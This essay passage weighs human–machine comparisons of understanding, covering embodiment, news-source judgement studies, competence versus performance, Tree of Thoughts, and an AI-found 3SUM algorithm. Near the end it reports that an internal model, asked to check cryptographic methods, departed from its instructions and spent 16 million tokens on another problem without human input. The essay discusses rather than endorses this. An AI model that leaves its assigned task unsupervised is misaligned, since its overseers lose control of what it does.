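The argument that a body matters for understanding rests on relevance and error. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston argue that an organism's model includes what is good or bad for it, which helps it pick out the facts worth knowing. A need also makes mistakes bad for the organism, whether or not anyone marks them as mistakes. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) gives a small demonstration of how needs affect learning. Simulated agents that favoured one bodily need experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and so learned less about the others. The effect did not appear in other layouts of the simulated world, and where it did, the need both directed and limited what the agents learned.

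But people also understand things that have no bearing on their survival, such as how long a glass takes to fall on the Moon. A defender of the embodied view can reply that people built this understanding from concepts they acquired while staying alive. That may well be true, but it only explains where the concepts came from. Working out the fall correctly, and knowing why gravity makes the difference, doesn't require a stake at the time. Having a stake therefore seems useful for deciding what is worth understanding, but not necessary for functional or explanatory understanding. Whether it is necessary for representational understanding depends on whether training can give a representation its function, as Beckmann and Queloz argue.

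The link with caring is closer. Caring about something means, in part, that it matters to you how things turn out. Some outcomes are worse for an organism, whether or not anyone else minds, because they damage or kill it. It is hard to say what would be worse for a stored set of weights. The best reply is that people often care about things other than their own survival, and sometimes risk their lives for them, as when a parent runs into a burning house to save a child. If people can care about someone else's life, perhaps caring doesn't have to begin with one's own. However, the parent is a living being whose capacity to care evolved among creatures that had to survive and raise young. The example shows that caring can extend beyond one's own survival, but it leaves open whether caring could exist in something that never had anything to lose.

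Those who link consciousness to regulating a living body can point to hunger, thirst and pain, which are experiences of how the body is doing. If all experience grew out of feelings like these, a system with no body to regulate would have no basis for experience. The opposing view is that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* proposes that active inference is necessary for any change in what a person consciously perceives. But it defines active inference broadly, to include any process, anywhere in the system, that adjusts the weight of signals as part of a policy for action. That would tie consciousness to a form of control that a machine might have without being alive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly suggests that some of what consciousness requires could emerge in AI from adaptive interaction,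 but denies that this makes current systems conscious.

Maintaining oneself is probably not enough for consciousness, since bacteria and plants do it and few people think either is conscious. Whether it is necessary is much harder to find out, because everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive and so maintains itself.

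## What a comparison between humans and machines can establish

Researchers who compare people with language models usually observe answers and scores, then draw conclusions about what lies behind them. Four inferences recur in the dispute about understanding:

- Similar output shows a similar process.
- A different process shows that a capacity is missing.
- Failure on a test shows a lack of competence.
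- Success on a test shows understanding.

People who think models understand tend to rely on the first and last, and critics on the other two. All four can lead to a true conclusion, but each needs further evidence to support it.

### From similar output to similar process

Scientific American's article on how models judge news sources describes one experiment with 50 people and six models. The original paper, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), reports two separate studies.

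In one study, six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, whose experts assess factors such as editorial standards and ownership. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and two models classified about a third of those as unreliable.

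The researchers then gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. A model that does nearly as well without seeing a page can't be judging outlets the way NewsGuard's experts do. It probably relies on what it picked up about each outlet from its training text.

Loru and colleagues suggest that models use "lexical associations and statistical priors" where people would reason about the context. But the models could also have produced this result by relying on an outlet's reputation, just as a person who knew a newspaper's reputation could rate it from its name alone. The article in Scientific American lists reputation among the things people consider, and claims that models cannot take this step. A better test would show people and models a page that contradicts the outlet's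 reputation, such as one promoting miracle cures under the name of a respected newspaper. A person or model that relied only on reputation would still call the page reliable.

The other study compared the 50 people with a single system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each person chose and ranked five of six criteria and browsed six Italian news sites. They rated each site on the chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. The Gemini system followed the same steps, but some sites blocked it, so the comparison covered only 27 outlets.

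The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified every unreliable outlet, but it also rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable. Gemini and the people both usually ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also tended to rank transparency about ownership highly, as professional fact-checkers do, while the untrained people often ranked it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

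*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. We can easily make this mistake if we describe how careful readers judge the news and then assume that ordinary people do the same.

### Whether stated reasons reveal how anyone judges

In the published experiment, only the models produced explanations. The people gave rankings, ratings and yes-or-no answers, so the experiment can't show that the two groups justify their judgments differently. The magazine article nevertheless says that people justified their ratings by referring to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language.

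The paper draws a similar contrast from the rankings. It says people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, while models that did so were drawing on associations learned in training. Both gave the same answer, so the contrast comes from what the researchers already believed about people and models. They cite other research in support, but some of it shows people relying on superficial cues.

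Written reasons from both groups would have helped only a little. The models that Freedman and Toni tested often failed to name the attribute that best explained their choices. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a more extreme case in which models learned to write a row of meaningless dots before answering. With the dots, they scored 94% to 100% on problems they couldn't solve without them. The dots gave the network more steps to compute an answer but didn't explain the answer.

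People's explanations of their own judgements are unreliable too. *Beyond Epistemia* points out that people often rationalise views they formed for other reasons, and cites the psychologist Nick Chater, who argues that the mind improvises its interpretations. Whether a stated reason comes from a person or a model, researchers can treat it as a hypothesis and test it. If someone says they distrust a site because of its emotional language, researchers can rewrite the page in a calmer tone and see whether the person's judgement changes.

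Researchers can change a model's internal state and then ask it exactly the same question again. Salehjahromi and colleagues note that researchers can rarely make such a selective change in a human brain. We may therefore have better evidence about how models reach their judgments than about how people do.

### From a different process to a missing capacity

Even if models judge news sources in an unfamiliar way, it wouldn't follow that they can't judge them. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks real competence if its method differs substantially from a person's.

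Their example is addition, where competence depends on how well a method works on new cases. A program that looks up answers in a giant table of memorised sums isn't competent, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. A network that has learned a general method is competent even if no person adds that way, as with the small network that learned to add by making rotations around a circle.

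By the same standard, it is fair to criticize models that judge news by the outlet's reputation. They are likely to do badly on an outlet that opened last week, because it hasn't built a reputation yet. The criticism is fair because it concerns a limit of the method and applies equally to a person who uses it.

One could object that human thinking is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that it is a sensible place to start. But if we define a capacity partly by how the human brain carries it out, no computer can have it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

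This is a good answer for functional and explanatory understanding, which concern what a system can do or work out. It is weaker for experience, because setting physical make-up aside assumes that consciousness does not depend on a living body.

### From failure on a test to a lack of competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The paper gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about falling, but have too little control of their hands to show it.

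A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or choosing a suitable version of the task for each. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". This label seems less absurd given that the networks had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

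Language models can fail for equally superficial reasons:

- **The question adds a second task.** Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. Models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities they gave the two sentences.
- **People get more help.** In one study, people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.
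- **The model has too few steps.** An experimental model had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars. It favoured "jars" at first, but "glow sticks" after more rounds of internal computation.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring such obstacles and treating every failure as a lack of competence. But a determined defender can excuse any failure. Models that solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting, which those models did badly.

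People also have to keep count in the scrambled version, so it isn't obvious that counting is a separate skill. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to see whether the part that fails normally produces the model's successes. A simpler safeguard is for defenders to predict which change would remove the obstacle, then make that change. If the model still fails, as Nim did, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

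Even then, the result may apply only to the systems tested. Firestone's example of a lasting difference was that some image networks could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same. Some researchers attributed this to a lack of feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback.

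### Comparing a person with a model or with a system

The result of a comparison also depends on what the researchers count as the machine. Buckner argues that a language model on its own is the wrong thing to compare with a person. Early models such as GPT-3 had no lasting memories or goals and no workspace like the imagination. Buckner proposes treating the model as one part of a larger mind, with a role like that of inner speech.

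Small children often talk to themselves while they work. The psychologist Jean Piaget considered this a dead end in their development, but Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace uses words to remember the steps and direct attention. A language model could use words in the same way to keep track of steps and direct attention in a system with separate parts for seeing, remembering and acting.

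A program called Tree of Thoughts shows how much such a role can add. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player who starts by multiplying 5 by 7 gets 35, which can't be combined with 2 and 3 to make 24. Multiplying 3 by 5 instead gives 15, and adding 7 and 2 makes 24. GPT-4 alone solved 7.3% of a set of harder puzzles. When the program had it propose several first steps, assess them and continue from the promising ones, it solved 74%.

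On this view, asking whether a language model has memories is like asking whether a person's inner voice has them. The person remembers, and the voice helps organise what they do. The comparison has limits, since some people report almost no inner speech and still reason. In one study, they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words but seemed no worse at switching between tasks. Inner speech may be only one of several ways to coordinate a mind.

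*Beyond Epistemia*, by Federico Cabitza and Gianluca Colombo, accepts the warning by Quattrociocchi and colleagues about fluent but unchecked text, but not their stage-by-stage comparison of humans and language models. Moving a pen is necessary for writing out a legal argument, but it isn't a poor version of interpreting that argument. Likewise, splitting text into tokens may have no counterpart in human judgment. If so, listing the ways it falls short of perception tells us little.

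Cabitza and Colombo also object that the original comparison sets a person with a body, colleagues and institutions against a model on its own. People often misjudge causes and their own certainty, and much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and critics. Cabitza and Colombo therefore propose studying the whole practice, from the prompt to how the answer is used and who is responsible for the consequences.

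In their example, one doctor asks a general-purpose model for advice. Another uses the same model in a system that retrieves the relevant guideline, shows where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to verify each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second setup should be more reliable, even though the model is the same. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept this and still say that the model knows no more than before. Cabitza and Colombo would agree that these additions don't make the model something like a person.

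The widest boundary is the right one for deciding whether doctors should use such a system. It can't settle whether machines understand, because the doctor already understands medicine, so any system that includes the doctor contains some understanding. A test of machine understanding should include the machine's notes, tools and harness, but leave out anyone who could supply the understanding for it.

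### From success on a test to understanding

A model can pass a test without knowing the subject, like a student who has seen the answers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes two ways this can happen. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the model may piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen. The best protection is to test the model on a problem that nobody has solved but whose solution others can check.

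In 2026, AI systems solved several such problems. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11, the first three do. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many results in computer science rest on the assumption that no method can lower that exponent by any fixed amount. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved the assumption false:

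old method: about n² steps

new method: about n^1.9992 steps

For a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring other factors that affect running time. The result matters because it shows that a limit many researchers had relied on doesn't exist. The paper also gives a faster method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

An internal research model at Anthropic found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic methods whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed the new algorithm, first for typical cases and then for the worst case, producing 16 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who extended it. After they finished writing, another session with an internal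 model certified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat patterns from their training data, because the model can't have copied a solution that didn't exist. It may have combined known techniques in a new way, but mathematicians do that too. A critic can still say that everything a model writes comes from statistical patterns in its weights, but patterns in that broad sense include methods that can settle an open question, so the claim is no longer a reason to deny functional understanding.

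The proof is weaker evidence of explanatory understanding. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a Lean check shows that each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't show that whoever wrote the proof understood why the result holds. The model also extended its own method from typical cases to the worst case, which is better evidence of such understanding because it had to adapt the idea to harder conditions. Seeing how it applied the idea to problems someone else chose would be better evidence still.

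People did learn from this proof, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within weeks. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has shown mathematicians that the hypothesis is true but not why. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

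The 3SUM proof settles little about memory, motives or experience. The session used 16 million tokens, enough to fill the largest K2 model's context window 31 times, so it probably relied on notes, summaries or many separate attempts. Any of these could preserve useful results without the model reliving anything. The model's departure from its instructions may not show initiative, because a faster algorithm bears directly on whether the cryptographic methods are secure, and the model may still have been pursuing its task. The proof would be just as valid whether or not the model experienced anything while producing it.

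### Which comparisons researchers have made

The table matches claims about understanding with comparisons that would support them.

| Claim | Comparison that would support it | Has anyone made it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models can use what they know on new problems as well as people can | Both attempt new problems with equivalent instructions, practice and time | Partly. People and models played ARC-AGI-3, but under different conditions |
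| Models and people judge news sources by different methods | Both rate the same outlets while researchers vary the name and the content separately | No. Loru and colleagues withheld the content only from models |
| Models keep track of the situations that texts describe | Researchers edit a model's record of a scene and check that its answers change to match | Yes for Othello, but not for everyday scenes in general |
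| Models grasp why something is so | They solve new problems in which the cause changes, and researchers find the mechanism responsible | Only in part, and mostly in very small networks |
| Understanding doesn't require episodic memory | People with and without it take the same tests | Yes, for several kinds of understanding, in people with amnesia |
| Understanding requires none of the human capacities that models lack | A system without any of them passes a test that both sides accepted in advance | No. The two sides have not agreed on a test |
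| Models experience meaning | Researchers find a sign of experience that is reliable in people and also applies to machines | No. Researchers have not agreed on such a sign |
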